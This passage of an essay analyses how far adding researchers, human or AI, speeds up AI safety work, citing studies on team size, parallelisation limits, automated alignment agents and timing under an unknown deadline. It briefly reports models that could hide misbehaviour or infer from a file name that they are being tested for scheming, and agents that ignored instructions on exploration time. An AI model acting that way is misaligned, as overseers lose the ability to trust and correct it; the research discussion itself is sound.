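Output also depends on how a team divides its work. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* reports higher output where a few developers do most of the work. This resembles what Brooks called a surgical team, where one person does the critical work and everyone else supports them. A surgical team is a better model for a serial stage than ten equals dividing the stage between them.

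### Large scientific fields

The drawbacks of size may also affect whole fields. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and compared fields and years with few papers to those with many. Among other things, they measured how disruptive papers were. A paper is disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the older work it drew on, which suggests that it has replaced that work.

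| Papers the field publishes in a year | Share that disrupt more than they develop | Share in the top 5% for disruption | Number in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The last column multiplies the share by the number of papers, which makes the finding look less bleak. A hundred times as many papers come with about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.4. Between 10,000 and 100,000 papers, λ is nearer 0.2. These figures are very rough because they use papers as a proxy for researchers and citations as a proxy for progress, but they suggest that a larger field still produces more new ideas in total.

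New ideas may also be less likely to get noticed in a larger field. When a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers has a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation is 0.74, so the same papers tend to remain the most cited. Chu and Evans think that overloaded readers fall back on work they already know, and that new ideas arriving too fast prevent one another from gaining a following. Papers that eventually joined the top 0.1% took a median of nine years to get there in the smaller fields but less than one year in the largest, so very few papers in the largest fields rose gradually. This would be especially bad for conceptual alignment research if its best ideas take colleagues years to appreciate.

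Large fields also tend to be old, which could produce a similar pattern. Chu and Evans found that a field's size has an effect beyond that of time, but say they can't rule out other causes.

### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics should be a good place to look for minimum times, because a conjecture has a date when it was stated and often a date when it was settled. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) found usable dates for 144 conjectures on Wikipedia's list, of which mathematicians had resolved 60 by January 2012. The simplest model that fitted the data gave each conjecture a constant 1% chance of being solved each year, or an average wait of 100 years.

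That number is a poor basis for planning alignment research. Conjectures usually get onto such a list because people have failed to solve them for a long time, and Hisano and Sornette think it is missing many that took a few years to a few decades. The wait also doesn't measure work, since decades can pass without anyone trying to solve a conjecture. The list also contains little information about λ. The number of conjectures grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth of world population, which Hisano and Sornette used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If both grow together, the number of mathematicians per conjecture hardly changes, so the data can't show the effect of putting more people on each one.

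Some results come from long chains of research. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists the proof of Wagner's conjecture, a statement about networks, which was published in twenty papers between 1983 and 2004. A larger group might have finished the proof sooner.

### Whether alignment researchers stack

Nate Soares expects hiring to speed the work up less than most of these estimates suggest. In *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack*, he argues that a strong newcomer to alignment usually opens a new direction instead of speeding up an existing one. Ten such people would pursue ten agendas, each at the speed of one person. The field would do ten times as much research, but λ for any one agenda would be close to zero.

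This impression comes from a small field, and the field's size might partly explain it. One commenter guessed from his time in academia that two competent researchers have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing both an approach to a new problem and the rapport to make each other more productive. He wasn't surprised that ten or so recruits had produced no match. Ten people form only 45 pairs. At his odds, a field needs between 21 and 46 people before it can expect one good pair, and the number of good pairs grows with the square of the field's size, provided that people meet. If he is right, adding alignment researchers could begin to speed up the work as the field grows.

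More researchers can try more directions, which raises the chance that one works. If each of a hundred independent teams has a 1% chance of solving the problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The quality of the best idea also rises, though slowly if quality follows a bell curve: the best of ten ideas is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5.

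These gains depend on the bets being independent. Ten independent bets with a 20% chance each give an 89% chance of at least one success. But if all ten researchers share an assumption that has a 50% chance of being wrong, and every bet fails if it is wrong, the chance of any success can't exceed 50%, no matter how many more people join with the same assumption. Recruits from a different discipline may therefore be worth more than more graduates of the same training programme.

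Supporters of Soares's view can reply that each bet may still need a minimum time. Suppose an attempt takes 20 years on average and is equally likely to succeed in any year. With ten such attempts, the first success comes after two years on average. If the average is still 20 years but no attempt can succeed in the first ten, the first success comes after an average of 11 years with ten attempts and just over ten years with a hundred. If AGI is eight years away, hiring would help a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

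The conjecture data can't settle whether there is a minimum time. The constant 1% chance that Hisano and Sornette fitted has no minimum in it, but they first removed every wait shorter than 20 years, because so many of the short ones were missing, and that is the range where a minimum would show. For now, the case for a long minimum in alignment rests mostly on Soares's reading of the history of science.

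### Making serial work more parallel

One critic of the serial view says that institutions such as peer review already make naturally serial work more parallel, and thinks they have let mathematicians explore new areas quite quickly. Peer review does let people build on a result without rederiving it. But it spreads only the work of checking a result across more people, and it adds a delay.

Thomas Hales and his student found a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, and a larger group later made certain it was correct. Hales announced the proof in 1998. After several years, the referees were 99% certain of it but couldn't verify all the computer calculations. Hales then led a collaboration that rewrote the whole argument in a form a computer could check, finishing in 2014. Many people could work on this at once because the software checked that each piece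 was correct.

Open collaboration has sometimes sped up the finding as well. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result in combinatorics. Twenty-seven people wrote about 800 comments in this first Polymath project, and after 37 days Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. But he had given them a known theorem and a proposed approach, and several later Polymath projects stalled.

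The eighth project is more useful to a planner because its progress can be measured with a number. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. Within months, Polymath participants reduced that figure to 4,680 by improving separate parts of his argument. James Maynard, also working alone, then reduced it to 600 with a different method, and the collaboration used his ideas to reach 246. The group was very good at improving existing methods, but individuals made the two largest conceptual steps.

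Mathematicians have also divided a theory into smaller questions on a much larger scale. Kang and colleagues write that Burnside's conjecture, about algebraic objects called finite groups, was proved in 1962, sixty years after it was stated. The methods in that proof helped make it possible to attempt a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups. Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step plan in 1972, and around a hundred mathematicians contributed to the whole effort. They announced that the list was complete in the early 1980s, but the proof of one case had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004. The plan let many people work at once, but it also allowed everyone to assume that somebody else had finished a piece.

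Alignment could copy all of this for problems that someone has already stated well. Before a problem is well stated, the options are more modest. Besides taking other tasks off a theorist, a programme can give her tutors who save her months of reading, or put her in a small team with a programmer and a manager who keeps them on the same problem. Neither would let a hundred people share the work of reframing the problem.

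### Signs that a team is too large

A research lead can estimate λ for her own team from its records. If the team grew from 10 people to 20 and went from 12 comparable results a quarter to 15, then

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(15/12)}{\ln(20/10)} \approx 0.32$$

The original ten researchers had been producing 12 results, and the ten newcomers added three. The results have to be comparable, because if the later ones are harder, the estimate of how much the newcomers helped will be too low. A team has clearly passed its useful size when extra people no longer raise its output. It may have passed that size well before then, if the last ten recruits would have done more good as a separate team trying another approach.

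Several problems tend to appear before the totals change:

- People discover that they have been doing the same work without knowing it.
- Finished results wait for the one or two people who understand how the pieces fit together. Hiring more researchers makes this queue longer.
- Experienced researchers lose more hours to training and meetings than the newcomers will give back before the deadline.
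- Most new staff get tasks with years to spare, because nobody else can usefully join the work on the critical path.
- Researchers stop reading one another's work, and a new idea gets a hearing only if its author presents it as a variation on an established agenda.

A lead who suspects that her team is too large can move a third of it to other work for a month. If the results on the critical path arrive no later, the team was too large for that stage, although she may want everyone back once the stage ends and the work can be divided again. Software managers have a more drastic version called the Bermuda plan, which removes most of the developers and leaves the rest to finish the project.

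## What AI researchers change

So far, new members of research teams have been people, who take years to train and think about as fast as their colleagues. An AI researcher can differ in both respects. Developers can run many copies of it, which resembles hiring more people. Each copy may also think faster than a person, and later versions may have better judgement about what to try, but neither of these changes resembles hiring.

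### Copies, speed and judgement

Extra copies of an AI researcher help with work that can be divided among them. Faster thinking helps with that work too, but it also shortens work that must be done in sequence, because a copy that finishes one step sooner can start the next one sooner. Better judgement shortens sequential work by leaving out steps that would have led nowhere.

Consider a chain with 10 years of thinking and 5 years of experiments, where each stage depends on the one before. If thinking runs $s$ times faster and the experiments take as long as ever, the chain takes

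$$T = \frac{10}{s} + 5$$

years, which comes to 5.5 years when $s$ is 20.

| Who does the research | Thinking | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 years | 5 years | 15 years |
| A thousand copies at human speed | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| One copy, 20 times faster | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| A thousand copies, 20 times faster | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| One copy, 20 times faster, whose judgement avoids two years of useless experiments | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

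The thousand copies save nothing because there is never more than one stage that anyone can work on.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law to AI by replacing the share of the work that people can divide with the share that AI can speed up, and the number of workers with how many times faster AI does that share. In his example, AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster, but the whole job goes only about 65% faster. Two-thirds of the chain above is thinking, so making thinking 20 times faster would speed up the whole chain 2.7 times, and no increase in thinking speed could speed it up more than 3 times. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic because the bottlenecks themselves may change. For instance, AI might well design shorter experiments. There would be a strong incentive to do so, since experiments would take up 91% of the remaining time once thinking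 ran 20 times faster. Another tenfold increase in thinking speed would then save about five months, while cutting a quarter off the experiments would save fifteen.

Some of the extra speed comes simply from longer hours. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems can work around the clock. A full week has 4.2 times as many hours as a 40-hour working week. Growth models tend to treat extra speed like extra headcount, because they add all research effort into one total before applying the parallelisation exponent λ. That seems wrong, because a tool that makes ten researchers twice as fast doesn't add anyone who could duplicate their work or need a meeting. The penalty for crowding therefore shouldn't apply.

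Copies are also a poor substitute for judgement. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard growth model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, which seems right.

Developers could run many copies of an AI researcher, though. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that do AI research as well as experts and cost about as much to run as today's. They estimate that one leading developer's present computing power could then sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. But a research programme might not have useful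 work for millions.

### Trammell's model

Philip Trammell's answer is that at any given time it could use only so many. In his model, useful research input is the smaller of two quantities:

$$I_{\text{useful}} = \min(I, P)$$

$I$ is the raw input, such as the number of AI researchers, and $P$ is the amount of input that parallelisation technology can absorb. Parallelisation technology is his term for the tools and organisation that let more researchers work usefully at once. If a laboratory's tools can coordinate 10,000 agents, going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 multiplies its useful input by ten, but going from 10,000 to a million adds nothing until the tools improve.

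Trammell illustrates the ceiling with engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them run the tests in parallel and so raise $P$. His example of parallelisation technology for AI research is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

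The ceiling matters most for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, and progress keeps accelerating. Once AI has automated AI research, the outcome in Trammell's model depends on how fast $P$ grows.

| Growth of parallelisation technology | What follows |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research input | The ceiling doesn't matter, and the usual models give the right answer |
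| Faster than the technological frontier, but slower than research input | There is still an explosion, but a slower one |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may become faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

He describes two bottlenecks that could keep $P$ low. One is the serial depth of experiments. For AI, the longest serial stage is probably the training run, which Chan, Winter and colleagues put at three months or more for some current models. If each generation of models needed a three-month run and had to help design the next, there could be at most four generations a year, however large the workforce. Developers can partly avoid this limit by improving a model after its main training or by making training more efficient, but nobody has direct evidence of how much either would help.

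The other bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results, spread themselves over the promising directions and combine what they produce. This may be easier for AI than for people. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, without years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies of one model share its biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, though he thinks today's AI teams are much less varied.

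Nobody has measured where the ceiling is. Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to combine them. If so, almost all the historical data come from periods when research was below the ceiling, so they can't show where it is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* models a gradual limit instead of a sharp ceiling, and credits the idea to Trammell. In this model, a fast-growing AI workforce does the most parallelisable tasks first, so each further batch of researchers faces tasks that are harder to divide.

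His proposed experiment, in which growing populations of agents work for a fixed time on NanoGPT, a small language model, would also show how much improving coordination tools changes the number of agents beyond which adding more stops helping. The paper behind the model suggests a cheaper option, which is to study the record of improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train NanoGPT as quickly as possible. If improvements work independently, different people could have found them at the same time, while those that work only in combination probably had to come in order.

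METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, has begun measuring AI agents on the same speedrun to find an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people improve the model more cheaply than the agent does. Very roughly, another 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. A larger budget could pay for more agents or for the same agents to work longer, so results of this kind can't show where Trammell's ceiling is.

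### Growth models without the ceiling

Tadepalli's model has no limit on how many AI researchers can be useful at once, but it divides AI research into tasks that all have to get done, so the tasks AI can't do limit overall progress. AI can improve in "capability", which is the share of tasks it can do, and in "efficiency", which is how much research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. Greater efficiency therefore has the same effect as running more AI researchers on the same chips.

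He assigns each margin a rate of return, which measures how many times the margin doubles when cumulative research effort doubles:

$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} \qquad\qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}$$

Here $\eta$ is the percentage by which efficiency rises when AI technology improves by 1%, and $\mu$ is the percentage by which the share of human-only tasks shrinks. The parameter $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can replace another, while $\lambda$ and $\beta$ mean the same as before. There is an explosion only if both returns exceed one. If only efficiency improves, the number of AI researchers grows but the tasks that only people can do hold up their work. A fixed number of AI researchers must cover more and more tasks if only capability improves.

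Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22) and the efficiency return at 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. Efficiency is the weaker margin in 80% of them, so the lack of a ceiling on parallel work in Trammell's model matters more than it appears to. If the number of AI researchers that can work together rose only 90% as fast as the number available, the efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to about 0.96, and the acceleration would die out. This calculation roughly combines two models, and neither author has tested it. But the central estimate is so close to one that even a mild limit on parallel work could determine whether the acceleration lasts. Tadepalli also leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so his 49% isn't an overall forecast.

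In the model in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, progress in one sector helps research in others, and higher output funds more research. A simple simulation with software research fully automated and 5% automation in other sectors reaches a singularity, meaning growth without limit in finite time, within six years. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reach a less dramatic conclusion because they emphasise weak links, the slowly improving tasks that limit everything depending on them. In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the result for any field depends on the share of tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. These three quantities could easily differ between capabilities research and safety research.

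### Ten failures with a score

The best evidence that AI can already do some safety research comes from Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, reported in August 2026. The paper has two titles, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes the evidence better than the broader *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

The agents worked on ten failures, including sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking, privacy violations and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel until they stopped improving or reached 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, write a short paper explaining it before seeing any results, and get its code past an AI monitor. It would then train a small model for about half an hour on a single chip and submit the model to a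 separate evaluator. All five posted their results and code to a shared forum and leaderboard so they could build on one another's work.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. The score on a benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

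The evaluator combined the benchmark scores using a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 27%. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities were also disqualified, which kept the agents from improving safety by making the model useless.

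For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the researchers earned $150.

This wasn't a fair comparison, and the Anthropic team doesn't present it as one. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, which a second attempt might have fixed. A fairer test would give people the same number of tries. Still, a cheap, tireless workforce makes it possible to try 150 methods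 in two days, which few human teams would do.

An earlier worry was that ten separate repairs might not work together in one model, so the team tested this on two larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each for a week and reduced all ten failures together. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the released model. That is impressive for 2,400 training examples, although the audit measured only the failures Sonnet was trying to fix.

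Problems like these suit parallel work because each attempt is short and needs no permission to start, and the score shows which attempt was best. Combining the results mostly means picking the best attempt or extending its code. People had already done the slower work of defining the failures.

Even here, the agents learned from one round to the next. If five agents made 150 attempts in 48 hours, each made about 30, at a little over an hour and a half per attempt. If each attempt had taken a week, 30 in a row would have taken seven months, and adding more agents wouldn't have shortened that. The Anthropic team expects a similar delay in studying harder failures, which may show up only when a model works on its own for days.

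The experiment also gives a little evidence about parallelisation technology. When the team removed the agents' shared forum in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. That was a single run, so the difference could be chance. The agents' methods also showed the sameness that worries Trammell. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach, and for power seeking, 95% used another. More varied ideas didn't go with better scores, so the sameness did no obvious harm on these problems. It would matter more on a problem where the usual approach was wrong.

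### Open-ended questions

AI agents have done much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Peter Kirgis and his co-authors took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished, and the researchers who wrote the papers judged the results.

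The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the original authors rejected both results. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They also ignored instructions about how long to spend exploring. They ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well on Anthropic's ten failures. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went similarly.

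Two questions is a small sample, and the original authors might undervalue approaches that differ from their own. The comparison between the two studies is still informative, because the model was the same and the agents on the open questions had three times as long. Those agents lacked a score to show them when they were wrong, and apparently the judgement to do without one. More copies might not have helped, since every copy could abandon the ambitious version of the question on the first day and answer the easy version instead.

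This finding may soon be out of date. Chan, Winter and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Anyone planning to leave difficult conceptual work to later AI systems is relying on AI improving at judgement as well as engineering.

### Errors that are hard to spot

Even if agents get better at open-ended research, somebody still has to know whether their answers are right. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI distinguish fuzzy tasks from crisp ones, such as mathematical proofs, whose results experts can verify. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Alignment has many of these hard tasks, such as deciding how much an experiment on a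 weak model reveals about a strong one.

Bowkis and colleagues think errors in AI-written research would be harder to catch than human ones, even if the AI systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards an agent for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that survive tend to be those people miss. An agent may also make mistakes no person would. In their example, an agent saves a test for scheming (when a model secretly pursues its own aims) as "scheming_test.py", and the model could infer from the file name that it is being tested. Later, agents may produce arguments that people can't follow, and so many of them that reviewers start to skim.

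More copies make one of their concerns worse. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and agents then write ten papers that each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose the papers all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, they would report good news whether or not the model was scheming. The chance is then about 9%. A thousand more papers resting on that assumption would leave it at about 9%, but an overseer who treated them as independent would put it near zero.

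Human researchers share assumptions too, and science has usually recovered from its mistakes because later work exposed them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment may not get that chance, since people could deploy a misaligned AI before discovering the error. This is the strongest part of their case for very capable systems. It is less convincing for today's models, whose failures are often easy to see and usually not catastrophic, and they accept that people can test alignment methods on weaker models. The argument also doesn't apply to crisp safety work, where researchers can rely mostly on a proof checker or a good benchmark to evaluate results.

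They suggest several ways to make fuzzy work easier to check. One is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results that carry most of its information, so that people can examine those closely. If this worked, it would be parallelisation technology for safety research, because it would let human reviewers use more AI work.

### Whether AI labour helps capabilities more than safety

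The usual argument that AI researchers will speed up capabilities more than safety is that capabilities research gets better feedback. A capabilities researcher trains a model, measures it on a benchmark and tries again. A safety researcher often can't measure what matters, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that a model may hide its misbehaviour, which makes it hard to know whether safety is improving. Even after its own success, the Anthropic team is similarly concerned that alignment may keep improving but more slowly than capability, because good feedback is easier to get for capability. Protection against misuse can also depend on slow physical work. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and deliver it to each patient.

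People sometimes underrate the opposite view. Some safety experiments are very short. Anthropic's agents needed half an hour of training per attempt, while training a new generation of models can take several months. AI can also help with supervision by building tools that look for misbehaviour and by keeping detailed logs of its own work, which few human researchers would tolerate. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that defence may gain more in forecasting. If AI learns to predict attacks before it learns to help with weapons of mass destruction, automation would improve protection at each level of danger.

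Faster thinking could even favour safety research, because the work that people call serial is mostly thinking. If thinking ran 20 times faster, a ten-year conceptual chain with nine years of thinking and one year of experiments would take about a year and a half. A ten-year capabilities chain split evenly between thinking and experiments would still take five and a quarter years. But this calculation assumes that AI can do the conceptual thinking, and the open-ended case studies give little reason to expect that from current models. It also leaves out human review. If people needed two years to check the reasoning, the conceptual chain would take nearly three and a half years, and hurrying the review would defeat its purpose. Capabilities researchers can often use a benchmark to check their results instead.

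On present evidence, AI labour probably helps capabilities research more than safety research. Current agents are much better at engineering and at improving a score than at choosing research questions, and a larger part of safety research seems to depend on choosing them well. The advantage for capabilities could shrink or reverse if agents' judgement improves and people find reliable ways to check work that is hard to score. It would also shrink if safety researchers turned more of their problems into ones with a trustworthy score, since AI labour is already cheap and effective on those.

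Nobody has good data on the size of the gap. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that it is unclear whether AI has raised the productivity of safety teams by more or less than that of other teams. They recommend that companies track the difference. The simplest ways are to test AI systems on both kinds of research and to survey staff about how much AI speeds up their work. Randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI would be more convincing but take much more effort. All of these results would need careful interpretation, because safety researchers who save time with AI may spend it on capabilities.

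## What to work on first when the deadline is unknown

Nobody knows the deadline for AI safety, so choosing what to start this year is partly a bet on how many years are left. A team that knew its deadline could start each piece of work just in time to finish.

### Ord's reasons to start early or late

In his 2014 article on timing, Ord gives one reason to delay work, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another part of AI mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to solve her problem anyway. In either case, she would have achieved more by starting later.

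He weighs four considerations against this. A change of course does more good the sooner it happens. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or running an organisation better, brings benefits for longer if it comes early. Early labour can also produce growth. He thinks an hour of recruiting could bring in a hundred hours of work later, though he warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. He was least sure of the fourth consideration, serial depth, partly because he couldn't tell whether it outweighed the danger of picking the wrong problem.

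Ord guessed that direct research in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much as it would be later. He therefore recommended putting more effort into growth and course setting over the next decade and leaving more of the direct research for the decades after. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, earns the subject academic respect or helps with fundraising.

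Growth can't replace an early start on serial work, though. A field that spent all its early years recruiting would reach the important years with plenty of staff but no progress on its longest chain of serial work. Ord briefly cautions that enough time must be left for serial depth, but if the chains are long, this caveat is more important than the advice it qualifies.

Ord was planning for 25 to 35 years, because surveys at the time put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. The decade he set aside for growth and course setting ended in 2024. Twelve years after he wrote the article, the EA Forum promoted its copy, and a couple of readers thought the field had still invested too little in growth. By Ord's schedule, however, direct research should now be getting a larger share.

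### A rule for starting or waiting

Nearsightedness and the risk of missing the deadline can go into a single comparison. Suppose a project takes $D$ years and a team could begin now or wait $w$ years. Let $q_0$ be the chance that the question it would choose today is the right one, and $q_w$ the chance that the question it would choose after waiting is right. Let $S(t)$ be the chance that the deadline is more than $t$ years away. The team should start now if

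$$q_0 \, S(D) > q_w \, S(D+w)$$

The simplest assumption about the deadline is that it has the same chance of arriving every year. If that chance is 6%, then $S(t) = 0.94^t$, and waiting multiplies the chance of finishing in time by

$$\frac{S(D+w)}{S(D)} = \frac{0.94^{D+w}}{0.94^{D}} = 0.94^{w}$$

A three-year delay leaves 83% of the original chance of finishing before the deadline, so waiting is worthwhile only if it makes the team about a fifth more likely to choose the right question. Going from 50% to 60% would not quite break even. A team that is already more than 83% sure of its question can't gain by waiting three years, because even certainty wouldn't make up for the delay.

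The length of the project, $D$, has dropped out of the calculation. Long and short chains lose the same fraction.

| Length of the chain | Chance of finishing in time if work starts now | If it starts in three years | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 88% | 73% | 83% |
| 10 years | 54% | 45% | 83% |
| 25 years | 21% | 18% | 83% |

The short chain loses 15 percentage points, and the long one about 4. So if a team has two projects that are equally useful on their own, and can do only one at a time, it should do the short one first. With a two-year project and a ten-year one, the team would finish an average of 1.36 projects before the deadline in that order, compared with 1.01 in the opposite order.

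The break-even point does depend on the yearly chance. At 3% a year, a three-year wait has to improve the choice of question by about a tenth, and at 15% by more than three-fifths. It also shows how strong Ord's guess of a tenth was. If waiting really made research ten times as valuable, then at 6% a year it would be worth waiting as long as 37 years. (His tenth includes the chance that somebody else does the work and the benefit of better tools, so it isn't purely about choosing the wrong question.)

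Nobody can measure $q_0$ directly, but a research lead can get a rough idea of it by counting how many of the questions her team planned to work on three years ago it would still choose. If the team would drop half of them, it should probably expect to drop about half of today's list too.

She should also ask where the better information would come from, since waiting alone won't produce it. Suppose each of two candidate questions has a 50% chance of being the right one, and a six-month trial would show which is. If the team picks one at random and starts an eight-year chain, it has a 30% chance of finishing the right work in time, compared with 59% if it runs the trial first. A short trial usually beats both starting immediately and waiting a long time, which is why Ord makes an exception for exploratory research.

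The most common way to misuse the rule is to apply it again each time the wait ends. A team that decides every three years that three more would help will, after nine years, have lost 43% of its chance without starting. Anyone who decides to wait should write down what they expect to learn and the date by which they will start regardless.

### When serial work should come first

The table above does not support the common advice to do the serial work first. That advice needs a further assumption, either that people will see the deadline coming or that they can add staff late to do the parallel work.

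Soares's example of AGI arriving in 26 years assumes that everyone knows the date, so the 25-year pieces have to start before the five-year ones. A warning has a similar effect even if the date is unknown until then. If people could count on five years' notice, they could postpone any work that takes less than five years until the notice came, and choose their questions with better information. They couldn't wait for the notice to start a ten-year chain of research.

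It is doubtful that anyone will get such a warning. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the events are upon us. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is somewhat more hopeful. It relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that capabilities won't make large jumps when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. But capabilities that grow gradually relative to inputs can still grow quickly over time if the inputs do, and gradual growth doesn't reveal which step will be the dangerous one.

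*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tries to estimate the value of a warning. In its model, funders divide money between research and influence over AI developers to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. A six-month warning in which funders spend a tenth of their money raises the model's measure of success by 36%, and a one-year warning in which they spend a fifth raises it by 56%. The prospect of a warning also increases the optimal amount to spend beforehand. The inputs are mostly guesses, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes and sometimes no longer. Even if these estimates are right, a warning of six months or a year would let people postpone only work that takes months.

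The second premise, that more staff will join later, is easier to defend. Suppose a programme needs six years of work that must be done in sequence and ten person-years of work that can be divided among people. One researcher starts alone, and ten more people will join her at the start of the sixth year.

| What she does first | Programme complete after | Chance of meeting the deadline at 6% a year |
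|---|---|---|
| The chain | 6 years | 69% |
| The divisible work | 11 years | 51% |

If she starts with the chain, the newcomers do all ten person-years of divisible work while she finishes the chain. If she starts with the divisible work, nobody begins the chain until five years have passed. If no newcomers come, the order makes no difference, because either way she needs sixteen years and has a 37% chance of finishing before the deadline. If the newcomers need two years of training, starting with the chain takes eight years instead of six but is still the better choice.

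Staff added late could be people or AI systems. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that AI workers would be much easier to hire in large numbers than people, since nobody would have to search for them. That would suit work that can be split into parts, and AI agents are already good at safety problems where results can be scored reliably. The note adds that if the deadline is short, there will be little time to train new researchers or use AI labour.

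Paying for staff later means saving money now, and those savings can be lost. When Cook and Corlouer published their model in October 2022, more than half of the $32 billion they counted as available to the effective altruism movement belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt less than three weeks later. They had concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year, compared with at most 3% at the time. In a different model, from the forum post *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate doesn't exceed 5% even with an early deadline, but its author says the model isn't correct.

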